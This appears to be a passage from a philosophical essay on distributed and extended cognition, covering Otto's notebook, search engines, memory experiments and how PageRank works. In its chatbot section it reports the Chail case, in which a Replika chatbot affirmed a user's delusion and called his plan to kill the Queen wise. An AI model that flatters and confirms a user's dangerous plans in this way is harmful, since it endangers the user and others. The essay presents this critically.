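It is a separate question whether he gains anything by doing so. Vaesen holds that we should keep the older description, in terms of two systems, if it explains as much as the newer one, in terms of a single system. He asks for detailed fieldwork to show that the newer description explains more. Vaesen cites Lisa Osbeck and Nancy Nersessian's research in biomedical engineering, which shows that the approach can be applied to science but not that it works better than earlier methods.

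Hubble's early history gives Giere some support. Its first images were blurred because the main mirror had the wrong shape. Scientists and engineers used the images to help work out the error, and in 1993 astronauts fitted optics to correct it. People's interpretation of the images thus led to a change in the telescope itself. Someone who studied only the telescope, or only the scientists' reasoning, would miss part of what happened, though Vaesen could still describe it as two systems affecting each other.

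Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011) that Vaesen had misinterpreted the "parity principle", which Giere rejects anyway. Vaesen uses the principle to treat people and artifacts as equivalent, since both transform and pass on representations. But two things that contribute to the same result can still differ, as when a pianist and a piano both contribute to a sonata but only the pianist knows the piece.

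### Thinking as a felt state

The cognitive scientists Itiel Dror and Stevan Harnad take a stricter view, under which Hubble would not count as a cognitive system. In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, they argue that thinking, understanding and knowing are mental states, and that a mental state is a state somebody feels. A telescope or a calculator can contribute to someone's thinking, but it does not think.

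They begin with breathing. The body usually controls it without our noticing, but deliberately taking a breath is cognitive because we are conscious while we do it, even though we don't know how the brain carries out the command. Memory works similarly. If someone asks for seven times nine, "sixty-three" comes to mind, and we are aware of the answer but not of the search that found it.

Dror and Harnad decide whether something has a mind by asking whether it could have a migraine, which stands for any feeling. When a budget is a headache for the US Congress, there are at most as many headaches as members, and Congress itself does not have an extra one. They also imagine conjoined twins who share every part of one body but have two minds. If the shared head ached, there would be two migraines, because each twin would feel one.

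Harnad and Dror (2006), in *Distributed Cognition: Cognizing, Autonomy and the Turing Test*, make the same point about groups. Each player in a string quartet can read music, but the quartet itself can't. Harnad and Dror accept that a single thinker could in principle emerge from many, as some amoebae join to form a slime mould, but they see nothing like it outside science fiction.

Dror and Harnad also argue against the wider use of "cognitive". One can describe a toaster and its bread as one system or two, and nothing depends on the choice. If "cognitive" no longer implies feeling, they say, it means little more than "functional", and it becomes a mystery why everything people used to call cognitive involved felt thought.

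The wider use of "cognition" still has some content, because remembering a bearing and inferring a position differ from toasting bread even when no one feels anything. Giere's distinction between the coal mine and the remote computer also gives a reason for where to draw a system's boundary. But his example of the scientific community, whose boundary is fuzzy, shows that such a reason is not always available.

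### The robot and the Web

Harnad and Dror would make an exception for a robot that can do everything a person can do, including seeing, moving and handling things. They require more than typed conversation, which Turing had proposed as a test for machines, because a team of people could pass that test by pretending to be one pen-pal. They call this cheating, like sitting an exam with friends, because it would teach us nothing about how a single brain works.

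Dror and Harnad think that a robot that passed the test would almost certainly have mental states, which would make it a thinker in its own right. Some of its parts could be miles away, connected by radio, and the activity spread across them would be real distributed cognition within what Dror and Harnad regard as a spread-out body. A telescope that the robot used would still be a tool, however, and several such robots working together would still be separate thinkers.

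It is hard to say exactly what separates a remote part of the robot from a tool, since Hubble is also connected to its users by radio. Dror and Harnad would answer that the remote part helps to generate the robot's abilities, while a telescope only supplies input. But they also raise a difficulty for this answer. Someone who cannot remember who wrote a line of poetry may wake the next morning with the name "Longfellow" in mind, or may find it with Google. In both cases, the person does not feel the search happening. Dror and Harnad leave it to the reader to decide whether Google could be part of the mechanism of thought, so their boundary at the skin is less secure than their migraine test.

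Dror and Harnad call the Web a "Cognitive Commons", in which people, databases and programs exchange information at a speed and on a scale that no individual could manage. They place it in a history of tools that began with language, which let people leave some of their thinking to others. Writing kept a record but slowed the exchange, and email and online discussion have brought it back towards the speed of conversation. Dror and Harnad expect such tools to change how people think and even how their brains develop.

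Dror and Harnad say that the people using the Web are still the ones who think. Programs that search the Web and exchange data with one another do things that would take thought if a person did them, but Dror and Harnad say that whether these programs are thinking seems as undecidable as whether the Earth as a whole is a living organism.

### Kravchenko's objection

In 2007, A. V. Kravchenko objected to confining cognition to the inside of a thinker. According to Harnad's *Maturana's Autopoietic Hermeneutics Versus Turing's Causal Methodology for Explaining Cognition*, Kravchenko wanted to replace Turing's approach with autopoiesis, the biologist Humberto Maturana's idea that living things are systems that produce and maintain themselves. Cognition would then be an interaction between organisms and their surroundings. When a bee finds its way home, for example, the cognition would not happen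 only inside the bee.

Harnad accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that "in the brain" may be too narrow, because a single-celled organism, if it thinks, does so without a brain. He also agreed that a robot might need biological materials to match human abilities. In his view, neither point implies that cognition extends beyond the body.

Harnad rejected Kravchenko's suggestion that he and Dror thought only computation went on inside a thinker. Computation works on symbols, which by themselves need someone outside to interpret them. He believes a thinker's symbols can do without an interpreter only if its senses and movements connect them to the world, so he wants a robot and not just a program that answers messages.

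Harnad mainly objected that autopoiesis gives researchers no definite problem. People trying to pass the Turing test know they have to build something with human abilities, and they can tell how far they have got. Harnad asked what there would be to explain, and what would count as explaining it, if cognition were all the interaction between organisms and their surroundings.

This is a fair challenge to a very general theory, but studies of particular systems can meet it. Hutchins, for example, could check his explanation of how the navigation team worked against his recordings. Harnad's own programme also has a gap. Building a successful robot would explain how something can do what people do, but Harnad thinks mental states are felt, and he accepts that nobody can test directly whether another person or a robot feels anything.

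### Cognition as work or as a state

A smaller example from Giere shows where the two sides disagree. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads. On paper, a person writes 4,104, then 3,648 and 3,192, each shifted one column further left than the line above, and adds them to get 359,784. Giere says the person and the paper do the multiplication together. On Dror and Harnad's view, only the person thinks, using the paper to hold marks.

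Both sides can agree on who wrote each figure and what would go wrong without the paper. They disagree about whether "cognition" means the work of getting from the question to the answer or the felt state of the person doing it. If it means the work, Hubble's computers take part in cognition when they remove specks from a picture, but if it means the felt state, they only prepare material for the astronomers to think about.

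Whichever meaning of "cognitive" we choose, we still have to decide when a system's work is evidence that it feels. Dror and Harnad think a robot with the full range of human abilities would give us as much reason to believe it had a mind as other people do. They do not think the same of a machine that can only multiply or clean up pictures. Someone who prefers Giere's use of "cognitive" could agree with them on both points.

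Hubble is not an agent in either sense. Astronomers choose what to observe, staff write the commands, and controllers decide when to bypass a safeguard. NASA might be an agent in the way a company may be, but that would depend on how its people make decisions together, not on the telescope's mirror and detectors.

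## A notebook, a search engine and the person who uses them

Dror and Harnad left open whether Google could be part of the mechanism of a person's thought. Clark and Chalmers had proposed the extended mind thesis in *The extended mind* (1998), a few months before Google became a company. In a footnote, they say they are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", so Clark was the more convinced.

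### Otto's notebook

In the video game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit gaps at the bottom of the screen. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while turning it with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. If so, the button's work should count too, because the only difference is that it happens outside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

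Philosophers call the rule behind this the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if we would readily call the same activity cognitive in someone's head.

Clark and Chalmers argue separately that beliefs, as well as processing, can extend outside the head. They compare Inga and Otto, who both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to the museum. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

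Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believes the address in his notebook even before he looks it up, mainly because this gives the simplest explanation of what he does. Saying that he believes only that the address is in the notebook would add a step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, since he relies on the notebook all day. Nobody adds a similar step for Inga by mentioning her beliefs about her own memory.

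They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. If beliefs explain where people go, the two men have different beliefs although nothing in their heads differs.

The claim covers standing beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the body. They also accept that Otto can't read his notebook in the dark. But Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, and nobody concludes that she loses her beliefs whenever she sleeps.

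Four features make Otto's case clear:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last condition, since a person might pick up an ordinary belief without being aware of it.

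### Does a search engine meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Much has changed since 1998 for people with everyday questions, such as whether cooked rice can be frozen.

Frequent use of a search engine is not enough to meet the first condition. She may well use one every day. Heersmink and Sutton's *Cognition and the Web* cites a survey of American college students that found Google was the site they used most. But she answers most questions from memory and sometimes says "I don't know" without looking anything up, whereas Otto hardly ever acts without his notebook.

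Online information has become easier to access. The philosopher Paul Smart objected in 2012 that someone who wants one fact from a Wikipedia page has to scroll through irrelevant text. A short answer at the top of the search results removes most of that objection.

People also seem to trust search engines quickly. In an eye-tracking study that Heersmink and Sutton describe, users preferred links near the top of Google's results even when the summaries lower down fitted the task better. This trust can be misplaced. When the philosopher Michael Lynch asked Google what had happened to the dinosaurs, the top answer came from a site that explained dinosaurs through the Bible. But the third condition requires only that the user accepts the answer, not that the answer is right. On Clark and Chalmers's account, the false belief that Otto's twin has about the museum is still his belief.

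The search engine most clearly fails the condition of past endorsement, because the person asking about rice has never seen the answer before. Robert Rupert shows why this condition is hard to give up in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). Otto can easily reach a directory enquiries operator by phone, and he believes whatever number the operator gives him. Without this fourth condition, Otto would seem to already know the number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd.

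Rupert argues that keeping the condition causes a different problem. Conscious acceptance happens inside the person. If nothing outside the body counts as a belief until it has passed through consciousness, the boundary that Clark and Chalmers wanted to remove still matters, and it becomes more natural to call the notebook a tool.

David Ludwig, whose argument Heersmink and Sutton report, makes a similar point with the case of Laura, who edits Wikipedia. She adds one fact to an entry but not another, and later forgets which one she added. She does the same thing when she looks up either fact, yet the fourth condition would make only one of them her belief, and only because of something she no longer remembers.

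Clark has changed his position. In 2008 he held that looking things up on Google with a phone did not meet the conditions of trust and past endorsement. In a 2014 paper with Harry Halpin and Michael Wheeler, he accepted that material on the Web may count as part of a person's cognitive system if it is suitably integrated into what guides her behaviour.

Searching for an unfamiliar fact is more like learning than remembering, so the fact is a poor candidate for an extended belief. Someone who keeps her own recipes in an online document and opens it whenever she cooks is much closer to Otto, although she uses the same phone to search.

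### Coupling and derived meaning

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that even Otto's notebook is outside his mind. One of their objections is that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. To mock the idea that close interaction is enough, they imagine a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

Clark replies that nobody thinks the pencil or the notebook has thoughts. A single neuron has no thoughts either, but it is part of a system that has them. The coupling matters because it lets the entry guide Otto as a stored memory guides Inga. This answers the joke about the pencil, but Clark's argument then depends on how similar the roles of the entry and the memory are.

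Adams and Aizawa also object that the entry "53rd Street" has only derived meaning, like any written words, whereas they hold that mental states have original meaning. Clark answers that some thinking inside the head relies on conventional signs too. A student may work out which pupils play both chess and football by picturing two overlapping circles. The overlap represents those pupils only by convention, but picturing the circles is surely part of the student's thinking.

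Adams and Aizawa can say that the student's mental picture still has original meaning as a picture of circles, even if a convention adds something to it. Ink on paper has no original meaning. But it's not obvious that every part of a cognitive process needs it. Otto's brain reads the entry and understands it, so if anything has original meaning, the whole system includes something that does.

The objection is more serious for beliefs than for processing. When a player rotates a shape by pressing a button, the player's brain can supply all the understanding. But if Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street while his notebook is shut, the street's name is recorded only in ink. Dennett would not object to that, since he thinks no mental state has original meaning, but anyone who disagrees with him has a reason to exclude the closed notebook from Otto's mind.

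### Rupert's comparison with human memory

Rupert holds that thinking depends heavily on outside things but does not include them, a view he calls "embedded" cognition. Similarly, a historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

Rupert's main evidence comes from experiments on memory. In one, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that everybody has divorced and remarried, so that John is now with Mary. They learn the new list more slowly than the first because their memory of the old pairs interferes. Rupert points out that a person who writes both lists down should not have this trouble, because having written "John, Sally" doesn't make it harder to write "John, Mary".

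People also remember things better when they have made the connections themselves. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked some people to read sentences such as "The cow chased the ball" and others to make up their own sentences linking the same two words. Those who had made up their own sentences were better at recalling "ball" when they later saw "cow". Both kinds of sentence would be equally easy to look up in a notebook.

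Clark and Chalmers regard differences between Otto and Inga as shallow so long as the information guides both of them in the same way. A defender could add that psychologists already recognise several memory systems inside the head, and that the notebook might be one more. Rupert replies that the internal systems have a lot in common, including the mathematical form of their learning and forgetting curves, and that a category of memory wide enough to include notebooks would explain very little.

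Whether the difference between Otto's notebook and ordinary memory matters depends on the question. A friend who wants to predict which street Otto will walk to needs to know only what the notebook says and that he trusts it. A psychologist who wants to predict how quickly he will learn a changed list needs to know whether he is writing it down or memorizing it. Rupert's evidence gives the psychologist a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of storage, but Clark and Chalmers were mostly concerned with explanations like the friend's.

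Other philosophers no longer look for similarities between external things and the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), by the philosopher Lucy Osler, describes their view that external things can extend thinking because they do what the brain does badly. Actors at the Globe Theatre in London used plot diagrams, props and the layout of the stage to keep track of an enormous number of parts. The props did not work like brain cells, and the actors could hardly have managed without them. But Rupert's embedded view also allows that people can do things with props that they couldn't do alone, so this example doesn't show which view is right.

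Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, adds an argument from simplicity. Psychologists get consistent results when they test the same person with many different materials, which suggests that there is at least one stable cognitive system inside the skin. An account of Otto has to include that system, the notebook and how he uses it. Rupert thinks that calling all of these together a second cognitive system explains nothing further. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, but they count the steps needed to explain an action rather than the number of systems, as Rupert does.

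He also offers a test for what belongs to a cognitive system. It asks how likely one mechanism is to contribute to a person's behaviour when others are contributing. When someone walks around furniture, the mechanism that detects edges almost always works alongside the one that finds shapes from shading:

P(edge detection | shape from shading) ≈ 1

In principle, one repeats this for every combination of mechanisms and every kind of intelligent behaviour the person has shown. The system consists of the mechanisms that keep appearing in the high-probability combinations.

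Something outside the body could pass the test, since the test doesn't depend on location, but a search engine probably would not. It helps someone find out about freezing rice, but it doesn't help her cross a room, follow a conversation or catch a ball. So if we know that her eyes are guiding her, we still know very little about whether Google is contributing too.

### Integration by degrees

Heersmink and Sutton think the yes-or-no question has distracted philosophers from studying how the Web affects people's thinking. They treat Clark and Chalmers's conditions as matters of degree and add several more. The more deeply a person and a resource are integrated, the better the case for treating them as one extended system. A resource that is only shallowly integrated supports the person's thinking from outside.

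They rated three sites for an idealised college student. Their ratings for Wikipedia and Google Search were:

| Dimension | Wikipedia | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which information flows | One-way | Two-way |
| Ease of access | High | High |
| How lasting the relation is | Low to high | High |
| Trust | Medium to high | High |
| Ease of use | High | High |
| Ease of understanding | High | Low to medium |
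| Fit to the individual | None | High |
| Change in the user's habits of thought | Low to medium | High |
| Overall | Low to medium | Medium to high |

These are judgements, not measurements, and Heersmink and Sutton warn that they do not apply to people in general. Google scores poorly for ease of understanding because most students don't know how it ranks pages.

Google also scores high for fit to the individual, but for a different reason than Otto's notebook. Otto chose every entry in his notebook, whereas Google adjusts its results to a user's history, often without her knowing, and this can steer her away from pages that would have corrected her. Heersmink and Sutton point out the difference, but their rating of "high" covers both cases.

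Heersmink and Sutton count integration as deepest only when each contribution to an exchange depends on the one before. For example, a couple married for more than forty years tried to remember a show from their honeymoon. The wife recalled that John Hanson was in it, which prompted the husband to say "Desert Song", and she recognised the title she had been unable to recall. Psychologists describe such couples as having a transactive memory, in which people divide up the work of remembering and prompt one another. In Heersmink and Sutton's view, web searches do not have enough of this back-and-forth to qualify, because the Web does not depend on the user as she depends on it.

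### Experiments on remembering and looking things up

If people use computers to store memories, they might try less hard to remember what they expect to find there. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reports four experiments that tested this.

In the first, 46 students answered trivia questions and then named the colour of each word in a series, a task known as a Stroop test, according to National Geographic's *The extended mind*. People are slower at this when a word's meaning holds their attention. After hard questions, the students were slower with words related to computers, such as "Google", than with ordinary words. Sparrow and colleagues took this to mean that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

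ABA Journal's *Availability of Online Information Affects Memory, Study Suggests* describes another experiment, in which people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, including one that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. They remembered fewer of the statements if they believed the computer would save them than if they believed it would erase them.

The last experiment compared memory for facts with memory for where they were saved. A summary for students, *Sparrow (2011)*, records that 34 Columbia undergraduates typed 30 statements and learned after each one which of six folders it had gone into. They had ten minutes to write down all the statements they could remember. They then saw part of each statement and had to name its folder. They often remembered the folder but not the statement. But the two tests were not equally hard, because the students had a reminder when naming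 the folders and none when recalling the statements.

The British Psychological Society pointed out that none of these experiments required anyone to search the Web, and that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. That weakens any claim that the Internet has had a special effect on memory. It would not weaken Clark and Chalmers's argument, because their example is a notebook.

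The colour-naming result has not held up well. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce it when they repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, generally with larger samples. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports a later replication attempt. By October 2020, other works had cited the original paper almost 1,300 times. These failures concern whether hard questions make people think of computers, so they leave open whether people remember less of what they expect a computer to save.

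In their meta-analysis *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) found that relying on the Internet instead of remembering was linked to mental workload and to people's confidence in their own thinking. It was more common on phones than on computers, and people who already knew a lot were less susceptible. This supports the general idea that easy access affects what people remember, but such links do not show what causes what. People with poor memories may look more things up, and looking things up may also give them less practice at remembering.

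In a series of experiments, Adrian Ward (2021) had some people answer general-knowledge questions with Google's help and others without it. Those who had used Google were afterwards more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test without the Internet.

Ward's participants were too optimistic about how well they would do without the Internet. This shows that people can lose track of the boundary between what they remember and what they have looked up, which is possible only if the boundary exists. Their failure to notice where their own knowledge ended is therefore not good evidence that the Internet had become part of their minds. Clark and Chalmers could accept that there is such a boundary, because Otto would also do badly in a test without his notebook.

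All these findings are compatible with Rupert's embedded view. A person who writes a shopping list may stop trying to remember the items, whether the list is part of her mind or a tool that her mind uses.

### From notebooks to chatbots

AI assistants fit the argument better than search engines in one respect, because a conversation can go back and forth many times. Clark applied his view to them in 2025 in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He argued that people have always built thinking systems that combine their brains with other things, and that AI continues this. He thought using such tools need not make people stupider, but that people would need to get better at judging when to trust them.

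Osler considers what happens when that trust is misplaced. She imagines a version of Otto who constantly uses a chatbot that keeps a record of their past conversations, and who has come to trust it. When he asks it to remind him of his favourite places in New York, its list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. Otto searches Manhattan for a place that he "remembers" but has never visited. The program might even produce a picture of him there, giving him a richer false memory.

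Osler argues that the mistake here is in the process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the program. Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition suggests instead that the entry was not among Otto's beliefs until he read and accepted it, because he had never told the program about the museum. After that he had an ordinary false belief from an unreliable source.

The example does show an important difference between a chatbot and a notebook. An entry in Otto's notebook stays as he wrote it unless somebody tampers with it, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so what he gets back may differ from what he put in even if nobody has interfered. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook, but did not answer. The same question arises when a chatbot returns something its user never put in, which can happen in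 ordinary use.

Osler's main example is the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he said he had come to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from the Star Wars films. He had spent weeks discussing this belief and his plan with a Replika chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. The chatbot's replies described the plan as wise and Chail as well trained. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis.

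The false beliefs came from Chail, but Osler argues that the conversations helped sustain and develop them. She calls the result a distributed delusion. In her view, the chatbot served both as a place to store and work out his ideas and as a companion who seemed to confirm them. A friend might have been alarmed or asked awkward questions, but the chatbot's replies treated his account as true and built on it. Osler thinks this is hard to prevent, because a chatbot usually has no way to check what people tell it about their own lives.

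Osler suggests that this apparent agreement may have helped turn Chail's belief into action, since people with delusions often do not act on them. She presents this as speculation. A single case can't show what he would have done without the chatbot. One could also describe the case as one man's delusion, made worse by a program that agreed with him. Osler thinks her warnings about chatbots hold even for readers who reject distributed cognition.

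She says that her phrase "distributed delusion" attributes no human psychological abilities to the machine, although it could suggest that two minds shared a belief. On her account, the program was part of the process that strengthened Chail's beliefs, and it did not need to have beliefs itself.

### Whose mind would grow

Similarly, if the argument about Otto works, his mind includes the notebook, but the notebook does not come to believe anything about the museum. It was Otto who wanted to see the exhibition and who accepted the address. In the same way, if an online document becomes part of a cook's memory, the beliefs in it are hers, and neither the company that stores it nor the program that finds it acquires any beliefs.

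This makes the extended mind compatible with the relay argument. Otto's notebook only passes on what he wrote in it, but Clark and Chalmers still count it as part of his mind. So someone could hold that a search engine only relays what other people have written and has no mind of its own, but sometimes becomes part of a user's mind.

Daniel Wegner suggested that people also become part of the machine. "We become part of the Internet in a way," he told Harvard Magazine, in *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*. People can contribute to what a machine does, but Clark and Chalmers's argument doesn't show that the machine therefore has a mind. Their argument starts with someone who already has beliefs and desires, and concerns what else is part of that person's mind. To apply it to a search engine, one would first have to show that the engine has beliefs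 and desires.

Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind might extend into another's. For example, a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about what she likes to eat. The waiter also has a mind of his own, but remembering her order isn't what gives him one.

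## Google's PageRank and the judgements of people who make links

Someone who searches for advice on freezing rice relies on many strangers. Some wrote the pages she finds, and others linked to those pages from their own sites. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, uses these links to rank pages. Nobody decided the resulting order, so PageRank is a good test of the claim that a search engine only passes on what people put in.

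### From links to scores

Early search engines mostly matched the words in a query with the words on a page, which could give poor results. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) reports that in November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. It also reports that a major engine responded to the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a three-word insult and a picture. Word matching often favoured very short pages like this because they contained little besides the query.

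Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, who were then at Stanford University and soon founded Google, borrowed from the study of scientific citations the idea that an article is probably important if many others cite it. Other researchers had already applied this idea to the web by counting the links to a page. Brin and Page changed the method so that a link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. A page with a single incoming link can therefore score well if that link is on Yahoo's home page.

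In the form that is now usual, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where

- PR(p) is the PageRank of page p;
- N is the number of pages in the collection;
- d is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1 that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85;
- q stands for each page that links to p, and Σ means that we add up the results for all of them;
- L(q) is the number of links on page q.

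Brin and Page explain the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who clicks on links and never goes back. At each page, the surfer follows one of the links with probability d, and otherwise gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there after a long time.

An error in the 1998 paper has confused readers since. The paper gives the first term as 1 − d, without dividing by N, but states that the scores add up to one. With that formula they add up to N, so every score is N times too large, though the order of the pages stays the same.

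### Three pages about rice

Suppose the whole Web consists of three pages about rice. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d at 0.85, the first term is 0.15 divided by 3, or 0.05, and the formula gives

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

These equations look circular, since we need C's score to find A's and A's score to find C's. A computer gets round this by giving every page the same score to begin with and then recalculating until the numbers stop changing:

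| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C comes first, just ahead of A. A and B have one incoming link each, so a simple count of links would rank them equally. A scores much higher than B because its link comes from C, which has a high score and links to nothing else, while B gets only half of A's influence.

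Now suppose the author of B adds a link to A, perhaps only to recommend a good page. A's score rises to 0.433 and overtakes C's, which falls to 0.333. B's own score also rises, from 0.215 to 0.234, although nobody has added a link to B, because A now has a higher score to share among the pages it links to.

A patient person can work all this out by hand for three pages. Brin and Page had mapped as many as 518 million links, and they report that a medium-sized workstation could calculate the scores of 26 million pages in a few hours. Nobody who added one of those links could have known how it would affect the ranking.

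### What the ranking adds

In the rice example, people wrote pages A, B and C and chose the links, but none of them stated that C should come before A or needed to have an opinion about it. The order is a new result, which counts against the relay argument that people supplied all the content of a machine's answers and that the machine only selects it and passes it on.

The links alone do not determine the order, although a defender of the argument could answer that the order was already implicit in them and the computer merely made it explicit. Brin and Page mention a variation in which the bored surfer jumps only to certain chosen pages, which would allow an engine to personalise its results. If the surfer in our example could jump to A or C but never to B, A would come first with 0.418 and C second with 0.404. The links would be the same, but the designers' decision about where the surfer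 can jump would have reversed the order of the top two pages.

The designers are also people, so the defender can still say that everything in the ranking goes back to human choices. This is true in the same sense that Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine originated nothing, even when it supplied figures that no astronomer had. It keeps the premise that the content came from people. The premise that the machine *only selects and passes on* that content is true if it means that the engine delivers each page without changing the words, but false if it means that the engine adds no information. The user learns something from the order of the results that she could not learn from any of the pages.

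The early Google indexed the words of a link under the page the link pointed to, since other people often describe a page better than its author does. This let it list pages it had never fetched. Brin and Page admit that it could even return a page that had never existed, if somebody had linked to it, but they thought they could sort the results so that this rarely happened.

### Elections and prices

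A system doesn't have a mind just because it produces a new result. When officials count the votes in an election, they may find that a candidate has won by 212 votes. No voter chose that margin, and nobody knew it before the count, but we don't conclude that the counting machine or the electorate has had a thought.

Votes can even produce a pattern that would be irrational in a single person. Suppose three people rank a park, a library and a swimming pool from best to worst. Ann's order is park, library, pool. Ben's is library, pool, park. Cal's is pool, park, library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. The majority's preferences form a circle, although each person's are consistent. So the result of combining judgements can be unlike any of the individual judgements, and combining them still doesn't require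 a mind.

The calculation most similar to PageRank may be one that the mathematician Edmund Landau suggested in 1895 for scoring chess tournaments, in which beating a strong player counts for more than beating a weak one. The resulting table of scores would provide new information about the players without knowing anything about chess.

A market price is a harder comparison, because it affects what people do next. If the wheat harvest fails, the price rises, bakers waste less flour and farmers sow more wheat, though few of them know how bad the harvest was. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) models the market as a control system spread across society. PageRank also affects the things it measures, since a high rank brings a page more readers and perhaps more links. But a thermostat also changes the temperature it measures. Feedback of this kind can keep something steady or push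 it in one direction without anyone or anything wanting that outcome.

These comparisons show only that the novelty of a search engine's rankings is not enough evidence that it has a mind. They do not rule out a mind, since people's brains also combine many small signals into results that none of the signals contains. But people also check conclusions against what they know about the subject, which PageRank does not do. A cook who reads that rice keeps for a year in the fridge may doubt the page however many sites link to it. PageRank uses only the links, so a false page that everyone links to will get a high score.

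### Heintz's system for assessing documents

Heintz (2006), in *Web Search engines and distributed assessment systems*, argues that the search engine and the people who make links assess web pages together.

Christophe Heintz begins with a visitor lost in a city. She can save time by asking a passer-by, but some passers-by don't know the way and others wrongly think they do. She gains nothing by asking if she then checks the directions by exploring the streets herself, but she may walk the wrong way if she doesn't. Her best option is to judge the person instead of the directions, for example by not asking anyone who looks like a tourist.

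People who search the Web have the same problem with far more passers-by. They cannot read every page. They could look up the pages' authors, but that information usually comes from other people, whom they would then have to judge too. A ranking lets them stop checking. They start near the top, where they will probably find something good enough, and they don't need to know how the page got there. Heintz points out that the guarantee of quality is then in their surroundings and need not be in their heads. The same was true of the pilots, who only had to see whether a needle was close to a marker.

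In Heintz's account, the people who make links assess the documents, and the search engine compiles their assessments into a usable form. Google's website gave a similar description in 2005, saying that Google "interprets a link from page A to page B as a vote" and gives more weight to votes from important pages. Google called this democratic, though most democracies count all votes equally.

Heintz finds a better parallel in science. A researcher cannot read everything in her field, so she relies on signs of quality such as citations, well-known journals and academic posts. No single person could produce these signs, because a scientist's reputation builds up over a career from the judgements of teachers, employers and referees. Patients depend on a similar system when they trust someone with the title of doctor. Heintz suggests that gossip after a Sunday service serves the same purpose,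 since people learn from it which neighbours are reliable. He concludes that search engines automated a very old arrangement and made it much larger and faster, but he doubts that they revolutionised it.

Heintz takes Hutchins's ship as his model, and the comparison fits the cognitive work, since millions of people each assess a few pages and the whole system produces an assessment of all of them. But the sailors knew that they were finding the ship's position, and they could hear and correct one another. Someone who links to her cousin's recipe for fried rice has no such common task in mind. Heintz writes that the engine hands out the job of assessment to Web users, but this is a figure of speech, because most of them would have made the same links if no engine had been counting. An agent is even harder to find here than on the ship's bridge. The link-makers and the company that runs the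 engine have their own aims, but nothing suggests that the system they form has further aims of its own.

The system can also go wrong in ways that a ship's team would notice. Heintz accepts that treating every link as a vote in favour is controversial. A food scientist who links to a dangerous recipe to warn her readers raises its score. High ranks are also worth money, and Brin and Page were already complaining in 1998 about companies that specialised in manipulating search engines.

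Even if everyone who makes links is honest, their judgements may not be independent, because people use search engines to find pages to link to. This is a problem for Heintz's argument that adding up many people's judgements should cancel out their individual biases. The method works best when people judge independently, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox and the high guesses offset the low ones. Heintz himself suspects that search engines direct attention to pages that already have many links, which then attract more, while new pages have difficulty getting any. If so, some of the apparent agreement among thousands of people is the effect of an earlier ranking. Similarly, more communication did not always improve the performance of Hutchins's simulated groups.

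Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, proposes a different way to combine people and machines, in which a machine's own cognitive process is at the centre and people are among its parts. Heintz treats the user's search, the link-makers' judgements and the engine's calculation as parts of one process with no such centre, and a study of it could start with any of the three.

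### Witness or filter

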